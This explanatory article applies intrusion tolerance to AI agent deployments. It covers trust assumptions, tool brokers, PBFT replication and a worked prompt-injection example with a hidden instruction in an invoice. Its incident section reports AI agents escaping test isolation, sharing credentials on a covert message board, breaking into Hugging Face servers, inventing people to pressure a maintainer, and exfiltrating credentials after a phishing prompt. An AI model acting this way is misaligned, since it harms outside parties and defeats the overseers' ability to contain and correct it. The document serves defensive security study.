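# Intrusion tolerance for AI agent deployments: staying safe when a component is already compromised

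## What does it mean to tolerate an intrusion?

Intrusion tolerance is the branch of security engineering that assumes an attacker will sooner or later control some part of a computer system. Designers arrange the rest so that the whole system still protects its secrets, gives correct results and, if possible, keeps working. The approach borrows from fault tolerance, the older practice of building machines that keep running when a part breaks. Intrusion-tolerant systems still use firewalls, passwords and patches, but they are also designed to handle attacks that get past these defenses.

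Most intrusion-tolerance methods were developed to protect file servers, databases or websites. An AI agent, a newer candidate for protection, is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, read the results and continue. The same agent may read email from strangers and be authorized to move money. Whether an older method helps protect agents depends on the assumptions behind it.

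The idea goes back to at least 1985, when Joni da Silva Fraga and David Powell presented a file system designed to survive both accidents and intruders. Deswarte's *Fragmentation-Redundancy-Scattering* explains the method. Software cuts each sensitive file into fragments that reveal nothing on their own, copies every fragment and scatters the copies over separate sites. An intruder at one site finds only meaningless pieces, and destroying them loses no data because other sites hold copies. The European Delta-4 project built a prototype. Two larger programmes followed around 2000, the European project MAFTIA and OASIS, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) reports MAFTIA's results. In *Organically Assured & Survivable Information Systems* (2003), OASIS's manager, Lala, counted 39 projects and presented tolerance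 as a third generation of security, after protection and detection.

### From attack to failure

In *Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation*, Verissimo, Correia and colleagues describe how malicious action makes a system fail through a chain of attack, vulnerability, intrusion and failure. They call this the AVI model, after the first three terms. A vulnerability is a flaw already present in the system, such as a coding error, a guessable password or an unprotected network port. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit one. Neither does harm alone, but an attack on a matching vulnerability causes an intrusion, which leaves some component under hostile influence. If nothing intervenes, a security failure follows, in which the system as a whole violates a property its owners need, for instance that only genuine suppliers receive money.

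Engineers can try to prevent intrusions by blocking attacks at a firewall, interrupting attacks in progress, avoiding flaws when they build the system and patching the flaws they find. Verissimo and colleagues consider perfect prevention infeasible because some attacks are unknown and new flaws keep appearing. There is little reason to think it is more feasible for language models. Intrusion tolerance applies after an intrusion has occurred and aims to keep it from causing a failure.

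An intrusion can leave a system in a wrong internal state that may later cause a failure. Veríssimo and colleagues call such a state an error in the MAFTIA paper, and an administrator account that nobody authorised is one example. They also divide a security policy into goals and rules. Breaking a goal is a failure, while breaking a rule indicates an error that there may still be time to address. Intrusion tolerance depends on this distinction, because if every internal anomaly counted as a breach, there would be nothing left to tolerate. A failure at one level is also a fault at the level above. For example, when a converter passes on a doctored document, the converter has failed, and that failure is an attack on the agent that receives the document.

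Tolerance takes three forms. Detection finds the intrusion or the error it caused. Recovery removes the effects. Masking produces the correct result despite the hostile component, usually through a vote in which only a minority of voters are compromised, and it works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

Detection needs an independent reference to compare against, which can be a profile of normal activity, a list of known bad patterns, the written rules or the behaviour of peers. Recovery can go backwards to a saved earlier state (a recovery point) or forwards to a new one, as when an organisation replaces stolen keys. Neither removes the weakness that let the intruder in, so someone still has to work out how the intruder entered, isolate the affected part and reconfigure the rest, or the same attack will succeed again. Masking needs the most equipment, typically at least 3*f* + 1 copies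 of a service to withstand *f* hostile ones.

Copies help against accidents because accidents seldom strike all of them at once, but an intruder who has found one flaw can try it on every copy. For this reason, Verissimo and colleagues warn against treating intrusions as just another kind of accident. Hostile faults can share a cause and tend to spread, and a hostile component may do anything, including sending different false messages to different peers. Engineers call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault.

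### Trust and trustworthiness

All three forms rely on some part that still works, such as an honest vote count or a clean copy to restore from. Verissimo and colleagues therefore distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. Component A trusts component B if A depends on B in a way that lets a misbehaving B make A go wrong, whatever anyone thinks of B. Trustworthiness is the degree to which B actually has the properties that A depends on. A designer should let A trust B only as far as B is trustworthy.

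The MAFTIA engineers applied this to a smart card that held cryptographic keys. They assumed that no attacker could get inside the card, but only for uses where breaking it would take far more effort than the damage would justify. They stated the assumption explicitly, so other engineers could dispute it.

Agent software often leaves its trust assumptions unstated. If the surrounding program carries out every payment that the model requests, the company trusts the model completely, whether or not anyone decided that it should. The threat model in *AGATE* (2026), a runtime defence for agents, states its assumptions explicitly. Tool descriptions, retrieved text and messages from other agents cannot authorise an action, and neither can the model's own statement that somebody approved it. *AGATE* also lists trusted components that are easy to forget, such as the code that intercepts tool calls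 and the channel that delivers a human's approval, because the small module that judges those calls depends on both.

### Staying safe and staying available

A system can be safe and useless. Valdes, Almgren and colleagues, in *An Architecture for an Adaptive Intrusion-Tolerant Server*, describe a web service where the trade-off shows up in small numbers. A proxy forwards each request to one or more of several differently built servers and compares their replies. Take five servers, one of them compromised:

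- If the proxy asks one server, a visitor has a one-in-five chance of receiving a corrupted page.
- If it asks two and requires them to match, no corrupted page gets out, but some visitors receive no answer unless the proxy goes on to ask more servers.
- If it asks three and takes the majority, correct service continues, with less capacity to go round.

An agent that halts at the first sign of trouble resembles the middle case. Government advice on agents contains the same tension. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends under a single heading that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human, and that they keep partial function when something fails. These recommendations conflict when an attacker can make ordinary cases look uncertain. An attacker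 who cannot steal from a company may settle for stopping it from paying its bills.

The agencies generally prefer "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", at least until standards mature. That preference seems right for payments, since a late payment is usually easier to repair than a wrong one. It is less obviously right for an agent that controls a cooling system, where doing nothing can itself cause damage.

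### The parts of an agent deployment

An accounts agent at a mid-sized company might read invoices that arrive by email, keep notes on suppliers and pay those suppliers from the company's bank account. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments. The actions run under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection is delayed.

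The model in an AI agent deployment only produces output. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the software layer between a model and its environment. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, stores state between calls, and carries out the model's tool calls, which are structured requests for action. The deployment also has other parts, and compromise means something different for each.

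| Part | In the accounts agent | What compromise means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads invoices, chooses tool calls | Its requests serve an attacker, or go wrong with no attacker present |
| Harness | Builds the model's input, executes calls, keeps logs | Limits and logs become unreliable, however well the model behaves |
| Tools | Mail reader, PDF converter, payment interface | False results reach the model, or a call does something other than its description |
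| Memory | Supplier notes, standing instructions | False entries steer later sessions |
| Credentials | Mailbox password, bank token | An attacker can act as the agent without going through it |
| Host | The machine that runs the harness | An attacker can alter whatever runs or rests there |
| Other agents | A purchasing agent that confirms deliveries | False messages arrive from a familiar sender |

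The damage can spread further in some rows than in others. If only the model is compromised, every harmful action must still pass through the harness as a tool call, where it can be stopped. An attacker who has stolen a bank token or taken over the host can act without passing through that checkpoint. Gertler and colleagues make a related distinction within the harness, between permissions and the sandbox that isolates a running process. A properly isolated process can still delete the files in its own workspace, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

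Designers disagree about which parts of a deployment to assume are compromised. *SafeHarness* (2026) assumes an adversary who may control any external channel but cannot directly modify the model's weights or the harness code. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which concerns agents that probe other systems for weaknesses, treats the agent's whole working environment as malicious and focuses on protecting the host and the infrastructure behind it. *SafeHarness*'s narrower assumption does not always hold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists a case in which a destructive instruction entered an official release of the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant, through a compromised build credential.

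*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that an agent may store tainted text in memory in one turn and read it much later, during a scheduled task or after a restart, so a filter that inspects one turn at a time can miss the connection. The text can also travel between agents. A weak agent gains influence over a powerful one if the powerful one takes the weak agent's output as working context.

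A model can also misbehave without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. Gertler and colleagues cite a real and more serious case. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, during internal tests of its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of their isolation and got into some of the company's research machines, as well as systems belonging to outsiders. The tests ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's deployed products.

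Under the AVI definitions, nobody had intruded into those models, because an intrusion requires an attack. "Compromised component" is the more useful term for agents because it covers any part that the rest of the system can no longer rely on, whatever the reason. Many of the same tolerance mechanisms still apply, since a payment to the wrong account needs to be stopped whether a fraudster or a misreading caused it. The cause matters more for repair. Restarting a hijacked agent from a clean copy removes the attacker's text, but if the behaviour comes from the model's weights, it will return after the restart.

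### One poisoned invoice

The accounts agent receives an email with an invoice for £4,800, apparently from a print shop that really did the work. The PDF also contains a sentence in small, pale type, written for any software that reads it. It says that the shop has changed banks, and that the new account number should be saved in the supplier notes and used from now on. This is a prompt injection, text in material the agent reads that is meant to make it follow an attacker's instructions. The model is vulnerable because it receives the invoice and its owner's instructions together as text and does not reliably keep them apart. The attack might still be prevented at this stage if a mail filter discards the message or the model ignores the sentence.

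Suppose neither happens, and the model writes the new number into its notes. The intrusion has succeeded and left an error, because company rules allow bank details to change only after a clerk has phoned the supplier, but no money has moved. The harness could label the note as coming from an outside email and keep it out of payment decisions. A nightly job could restore the notes from an earlier saved copy, which would remove the false entry even if nobody had noticed it. That works only if the copy is older than the invoice and the agent does not read the same email again in the morning.

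Two weeks later the bill falls due, and the model requests a transfer of £4,800 to the new account. The request is within the agent's authority. Veríssimo and colleagues distinguish theft of privilege, where an intruder gains new rights, from abuse of privilege, where the intruder misuses existing ones. This transfer is an abuse of privilege, so a check that only verifies that the agent may make payments will allow it.

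A better check sits in a tool broker, deterministic software outside the model that decides whether a tool call goes ahead. The broker looks up the print shop in a supplier register, finds a different account number and refuses the transfer. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness built at Amazon on this principle, so that injected text "can change what the model asks for but not what it may do". The protection is only as reliable as the register. If the agent can also edit the register, the attacker may use it to enter their own account number there, and the broker would then find a match and allow the transfer.

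Masking is also possible at this point. A second agent could prepare the payment separately, and the broker would release the money only if both agents chose the same account. But if both agents read the same corrupted notes, they will agree on the wrong account.

Refusing the transfer outright would leave the real print shop unpaid. The broker can instead hold that one transfer for a clerk, who calls the number on file rather than the one in the email, while payments to other suppliers go out as usual. If the broker also misses the change, the bank may delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account, and someone at the company may cancel it in time. Once the transfer settles, the chain is complete. The payment is now an external effect, a change outside the system that restoring the agent does not undo, so the company would still be missing £4,800 even if it restored every note and file to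 the day before the invoice arrived.

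## Why assume that an agent will be compromised?

The invoice example assumed that the model would obey a sentence hidden in a PDF, but good models usually ignore such sentences. A tool broker, a supplier register and nightly restores cost money and slow work down. Whether they are worth having depends on how often prevention fails over an agent's working life and how much damage one failure can do.

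### How far prevention gets

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports how often prompt injection succeeded against the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model on a benchmark from Gray Swan, which tests AI security. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Attackers who could try 100 times, adapting as they went, succeeded about 5 to 6% of the time. Anthropic has since built newer models, which may have lower rates.

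An agent in daily use may face many attacks. If each one succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a model that is a hundred times harder to fool.

| Independent attacks | Chance of at least one success at 0.1% each | At 0.001% each |
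|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

An agent's exposure depends on how many attacks it reads, so an accounts agent that has read 1,000 honest invoices has had no exposure. But emails cost almost nothing to send. If a better model makes each attack a hundred times less likely to succeed, an attacker can offset that by sending a hundred times as many emails.

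Anthropic's own figures do not fit the assumption that attempts are independent. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts should succeed 9.5% of the time. The measured rate was 5 to 6%, even though those attackers could learn from their failures. This is probably because the test cases differ. In some, nearly every attack fails, so further attempts add little, while in a few, attacks succeed easily.

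A single attack can succeed far more often than the average attack. In a phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

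This does not contradict the 0.1% figure, which is an average over many attacks on a benchmark. The phishing prompt was a single attack that kept working. Somebody who found such a prompt could send it to every company that uses the same model and rob them all in the same week. The 63% is therefore best read as an illustration of how small risks accumulate. A given company's real risk could be much lower for months and then jump when an attacker finds the right wording.

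The prompt also reached Claude through its own user. Anthropic's defences inside the model check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had apparently asked for the theft. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. In its view, the only defences that work in such a case are outside the model: a network rule that blocks the outgoing message and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach. When staff later shared the prompt on an internal chat system, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff then added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

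Attackers can sometimes compromise an agent without persuading the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with an attacker's command, and the harness ran the command at startup, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack.

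Attack rates also don't cover a model that oversteps without being attacked. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code stops about 83% of what the company calls overeager actions and lets the rest through.

### Three incidents in 2026

The July break-out from OpenAI's hacking tests began with Artifactory, an internal service that downloaded software packages. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, on isolated virtual machines. Each task requires a model to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The machines could reach Artifactory because the agents still needed to install packages. OpenAI's August technical report describes how agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board to share passwords and discoveries, although they were meant to work separately.

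The models were trying to pass the test and looked for the answers online. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and investigators traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw it had found. The people leading that response did not understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

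Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they suspected it held solutions. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Also on 19 July, agents running a different model found key material the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to become administrators again.

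The models misbehaved first, but Artifactory made the break-in possible. OpenAI had relied on it as a controlled way out of its network and had given many workloads the same credential for it. OpenAI's ordinary network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got round them through Artifactory.

Hugging Face did more to limit the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, explains that the intruder entered through software that processes uploaded datasets and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. A fuller timeline published eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identifies two initial entry points. An AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the break-in. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines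 and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

Narrow permissions limited what some agents could do. One agent took over a Hugging Face server, but the credentials it found there let it read only information about that machine, and its requests for other secrets failed. Other agents found broader credentials and got much further.

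During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safety filters on commercial models blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, which a company would have no reason to do if it expected prevention to work.

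The second incident happened without an escape, during a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it.

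Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, about one in five of its 43 runs, and for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even Mythos 5's rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because AISI traces most of the actions to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by the intended route.

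Here the model itself failed, and AISI had given it more access than the task needed. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, unlike the containment failure at OpenAI. It resembles the £4,800 transfer in the invoice example, which also stayed within the agent's permissions.

People outside AISI prevented the worst of the damage. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI received its first alert on 28 July, from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself. AISI shut down every run within an hour of that alert. It found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

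In the third incident, outside criminals stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports Binance's account that the thieves used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's internal AI tools. *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that they had controlled engineers' computers for months and used the AI tool to reach the systems that hold customers' coins.

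In the Binance hack, the attackers first compromised the engineers' machines and the software on them, then used the AI tool to move from one part of the company to another. Better resistance to prompt injection might not have helped, because somebody who controls an employee's computer can often give instructions as that employee. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert pointed to security failures in workplace AI as well as to the fake interviews.

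The limits on the damage at Binance took effect late. Withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital, which puts the sum blocked at $2.85 billion. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the exchange later rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. By 31 October, 98% of the affected holdings had been replenished, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). That protects customers but does not mean that the thieves returned anything. A smaller company could not have absorbed such a loss.

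These incidents are useful mainly as evidence of how compromise spreads. At OpenAI and Binance, the worst harm came after an intruder or a misbehaving model had moved from the first component to another one that trusted it. The incidents cannot establish how often agents are compromised, because two of them happened in hacking tests with safeguards turned off, and thousands of uneventful deployments are never reported.

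### What governments advise

The government guidance quoted earlier came out on 1 May 2026, before any of these incidents. It prioritises resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan accordingly. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, never giving them broad access, and extending their access in stages. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a task that has little value.

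Read strictly, the low-risk rule would stop the accounts agent from sending payments. It could still read invoices and prepare payments for a person to send. Many companies will find that too cautious, and the agencies do not apply the rule consistently. They also recommend that several agents approve riskier actions, along with a human when the stakes are highest, which would be unnecessary if agents never did anything risky. The rule makes most sense as a starting point for a company that has not yet worked out what its agent could do if it turned hostile.

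### Objections to planning for compromise

One objection is that prevention keeps improving and may be a better use of money. A developer trains a model once and every customer benefits, whereas each operator has to build and maintain its own limits. Those limits can also have side effects. When Anthropic isolated one product inside a virtual machine, customers' security software could no longer monitor the agent.

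OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives figures that support this view. The harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They were not running on these tests, but OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

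Those gains are large and worth having, but OpenAI measured them against an incident it had already studied closely, and the next one may look different. The monitoring result also supports planning for compromise, because catching an agent in the middle of a break-in is a form of detection, which is part of intrusion tolerance. Someone must then act on the alert, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run.

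Companies also tend to respond to better prevention by giving agents more power. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. If a model becomes ten times harder to hijack and its owner then lets it move a hundred times as much money, the expected loss is ten times as large.

Planning for compromise could also give people an excuse for weak prevention, and the incidents offer some support for this worry. AISI left internet access open because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic says that a tight boundary around an agent lets users relax their oversight. That is sensible if the boundary holds, but agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox even though OpenAI had tested it.

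Planning for compromise does not excuse weak prevention, because most tolerance mechanisms need compromise to be rare. Suppose three agents vote on each payment and, unrealistically, fail independently. If each agent is under hostile control 1% of the time, an attacker controls a majority about 0.03% of the time. If each is under hostile control 20% of the time, the attacker controls a majority about 10% of the time, so using three agents instead of one only halves the risk. Prevention and tolerance therefore need separate budgets and separate tests. OpenAI's response covered both. It is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and it is rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that any one workload, service or machine may be compromised.

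Other critics would say that nobody should deploy an agent dangerous enough to need all this, and sometimes they are right. Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. Planning for compromise helps an operator make the same decision about a particular job. The operator supposes that the agent is already hostile and lists what it could do with its present access before anyone stopped it. If the company could not survive the worst item and cannot prevent it, the agent should not have that access. An agent that controls a cooling system might well fail this test, while one that drafts payments for a clerk would probably pass.

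Withholding a model from release does not remove all the danger. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

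## How does replication mask a hostile component?

In the invoice example, the tool broker relied on the supplier register, so an attacker who controls the machine that stores the register could get a false transfer approved. The company could mask that machine by keeping the register on several machines and accepting an answer only when enough of them return it.

### Keeping the copies in step

The standard way to mask a hostile component is state machine replication. A state machine is a program whose data and answers depend only on its starting state and the requests it has received. Honest replicas that start with the same data and carry out the same requests in the same order will give the same answers. When at most *f* replicas are hostile, a client can accept any answer that *f* + 1 replicas give, because at least one of them is honest.

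Replicas have to agree on the order of requests before they act, even if one of them is trying to mislead the rest. Suppose a clerk updates the print shop's account number just as the broker looks it up. A replica that receives the update first answers with the new number, and a replica that receives the lookup first answers with the old one. Both are honest, but because their answers differ, the broker cannot tell whether one of them is lying.

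Verissimo and colleagues distinguish writing a value from updating it. Setting a supplier's phone number is a write, because the old number doesn't matter. Deducting £4,800 from a monthly spending limit is an update, because the result depends on the previous value. Replicas can handle writes without assumptions about timing, but updates need either timing assumptions or randomness.

### One request through PBFT

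*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, PBFT, that replicas use to agree on the order of requests. It works over a network that may lose, delay or reorder messages. Cryptographic authentication stops one replica from forging another's messages.

Take four replicas, A to D, of which at most one is hostile. One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups. With A as primary, the clerk's update goes through as follows:

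1. The clerk's computer signs the request and sends it to A.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, A gives the request a number, say 41, and sends the backups that number with a digest, a short fingerprint of the request. A backup accepts if the signatures are valid and it has not already accepted a different request as number 41. It rejects numbers outside a set range, since a hostile primary could otherwise use up the sequence by jumping to an enormous one.
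3. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepted the proposal tells all the other replicas. A replica counts the request as prepared once it has A's proposal and matching messages from 2*f* backups (here two, possibly including itself).
4. In the commit phase, each replica that has prepared the request announces this to the rest. A replica that holds 2*f* + 1 matching announcements (here three, including its own) carries out the request, after any with lower numbers.
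5. Each replica sends its result directly to the clerk's computer, which accepts a result when *f* + 1 replies match (here two).

The prepare phase prevents two different requests from both becoming number 41 while A is primary. The commit phase protects that numbering if the replicas replace A halfway through. Otherwise, one replica might carry out the update while the next primary, with no record of this, gave number 41 to another request. The commit phase ensures that at least *f* + 1 honest replicas have prepared a request before any replica carries it out. A new primary must collect messages from 2*f* + 1 replicas before it starts, and in a group of 3*f* + 1 these must include at least one of those honest replicas, which passes on evidence of the prepared request.

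A hostile primary can also do nothing. If the clerk's computer gets no answer, it sends the request to every replica, and each backup starts a timer. Backups whose timers run out call for a new primary. A change takes calls from at least *f* + 1 replicas, so hostile ones cannot force it alone. The role passes to the next replica in a fixed rotation, so hostile replicas can hold it at most *f* times in a row. The waiting time doubles after each failed attempt, to allow for a slow network.

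PBFT needs the timers only to keep the service making progress, and its answers stay correct however late messages arrive. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, expelled replicas that appeared faulty. Castro and Liskov point out that in such systems an attacker could take over one replica, keep it behaving correctly, and slow down the honest replicas until the group expelled them.

PBFT does much less against a hostile client. If an attacker steals the clerk's password and enters a false account number, all four replicas will record it. Castro and Liskov rely on access control to limit such damage. An agent that uses a replicated register is one of its clients, so replication does not stop a hijacked agent from making any change it is permitted to make.

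### Why one traitor takes four copies

Suppose there are *n* replicas and up to *f* are hostile. Hostile replicas may stay silent, so the system must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f* of them. But the silent replicas might be honest ones on slow connections, in which case all *f* hostile replicas are among those that answered.

Now take two decisions, each backed by *n* − *f* replicas. The two groups have 2(*n* − *f*) places between them, and only *n* replicas exist to fill them, so at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* replicas belong to both. If all of these were hostile, they could support one order in the first group and a different one in the second. To rule this out, the overlap must contain at least one honest replica:

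*n* − 2*f* > *f*, and therefore *n* > 3*f*.

The smallest group that satisfies this has 3*f* + 1 members. Castro and Liskov get the same inequality by counting replies. Of the *n* − *f* replicas that answer, *f* may send false replies, so the *n* − 2*f* honest ones must outnumber them.

Suppose one of three replicas, A, is hostile, and each decision needs support from two replicas. A sends B a message identifying request 41 as the clerk's update, and sends C a message identifying it as the broker's lookup. B and C each count their own support plus A's, so both proceed, but with different request orders.

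With four replicas, each decision needs three supporters. Suppose A, the primary, is hostile and supports one version with B and a different version with C. Each version then needs D's support to reach three. D is honest and supports only one version, so at most one can succeed. If D supports neither, the replicas decide nothing until the timers run out and B takes over as primary.

Tolerating two hostile replicas requires seven replicas in total, and tolerating three requires ten. Adding a fifth replica to a group of four slows the group down without allowing it to tolerate a second hostile one.

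### Getting by with fewer copies

Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, found that only the ordering of requests needs 3*f* + 1 replicas. One group of machines agrees on the order and issues a cryptographic certificate for it. A second group runs the application and can check the certificate, so nobody can mislead it about the order. The client accepts any answer that *f* + 1 machines in the second group give. With 2*f* + 1 machines in that group, at least *f* + 1 are honest and will give the same answer, so the client always gets enough matching replies. This design needs fewer application replicas, which are more expensive than ordering replicas because the ordering machines can run the same generic software for every application.

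A system can also prevent hostile replicas from telling different peers different things, which is called equivocation. *DuoBFT* (2020) explains how a small trusted component in each replica can do this with a counter that only goes up. The component gives each outgoing message a new counter value and signs the two together. A hostile replica can still lie, but it cannot send two different messages with the same value. Any two groups then need to share only one member, even a hostile one, because it must tell both groups the same thing. This requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, so 2*f* + 1 replicas suffice.

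MinBFT, one of two protocols in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance* by Veronese, Correia and colleagues, uses a trusted service of this kind. It tolerates one hostile replica with three machines and has one fewer phase than PBFT. In an earlier design that Verissimo and colleagues describe, the trusted components themselves order requests over a private network. They number a request only after *f* + 1 servers have submitted its digest, so at least one honest server has checked that the request is genuine.

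These savings depend on the trusted component. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) defends such designs against critics but accepts that many of them largely ignored rollback attacks. An attacker who controls the host may be able to restart the component from an old saved state, so that its counter issues the same values twice and equivocation becomes possible again. One answer is to treat any restarted component as permanently failed, but then the system loses a replica with each power cut.

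Saving the counter safely is also difficult. *Chimera* (2026) explains that the machine has to raise the counter and save its state, and it can crash between the two steps. When it restarts, the counter and the saved state don't match, which is also what a rollback attack looks like. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) shows that adding trusted components to only some replicas cannot raise the number of faults the system can tolerate unless more than two thirds of the replicas have one.

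The option that needs the fewest replicas is to stop whenever they disagree. If at most *f* replicas are hostile, then among *f* + 1 at least one is honest, so any unanimous answer has an honest replica behind it. However, a single hostile replica can halt the service. That may be acceptable for a payment that a clerk can check by phone.

| Arrangement | Replicas needed | For one traitor | What it depends on |
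|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | Sound cryptography, and a network that eventually delivers |
| Separate execution | 3*f* + 1 to order, 2*f* + 1 to execute | 4 and 3 | The same, but fewer copies of the application |
| Trusted counter or ordering component | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | Nobody can break into the component or rewind it |
| Stop on disagreement | *f* + 1 | 2 | The owner can accept an outage |

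### Why copying exposes secrets

Replication makes a system's answers harder to corrupt but its data easier to steal. An attacker has to control several replicas to corrupt an answer, but only the weakest one to read the data. Suppose each machine has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. With one machine, the risk of a wrong answer and the risk of a leak are both 2%. With four machines running PBFT, the chance that two or more are compromised, which is enough to break PBFT's guarantee, drops to about 0.2%. But the chance that at least one is compromised and leaks everything it holds rises to nearly 8%.

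Yin and colleagues point out that using more varied software makes this worse, because at least one version is more likely to have an exploitable flaw. Their remedy is a privacy firewall, a grid of filter machines between the executing machines, which hold the data, and everyone else. A filter passes on an answer only if enough of the executing machines have signed it. To withstand *h* hostile filters, the grid has *h* + 1 rows of *h* + 1 filters. At least one row then has no hostile filters and blocks leaks, and at least one path through the grid has no hostile filters and lets real answers out.

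The whole system needs nine computers, some of which do two jobs, to tolerate one hostile executing machine and one hostile machine elsewhere. It still leaks a little information, because a hostile machine might signal to an accomplice by delaying or reordering replies, and the ordering machines can see who sends requests and when.

### Splitting a secret

A server that only stores data doesn't need to be able to read it. The fragmentation scheme from the 1980s used this idea, and later designs save space with an erasure code, which turns a file into *n* fragments, any *k* of which can rebuild it. A one-gigabyte file spread over four servers, any two of which can rebuild it, takes up two gigabytes in total, compared with four for full copies. The code alone doesn't guarantee secrecy, so the owner encrypts the file before splitting it and has to find somewhere to keep the key.

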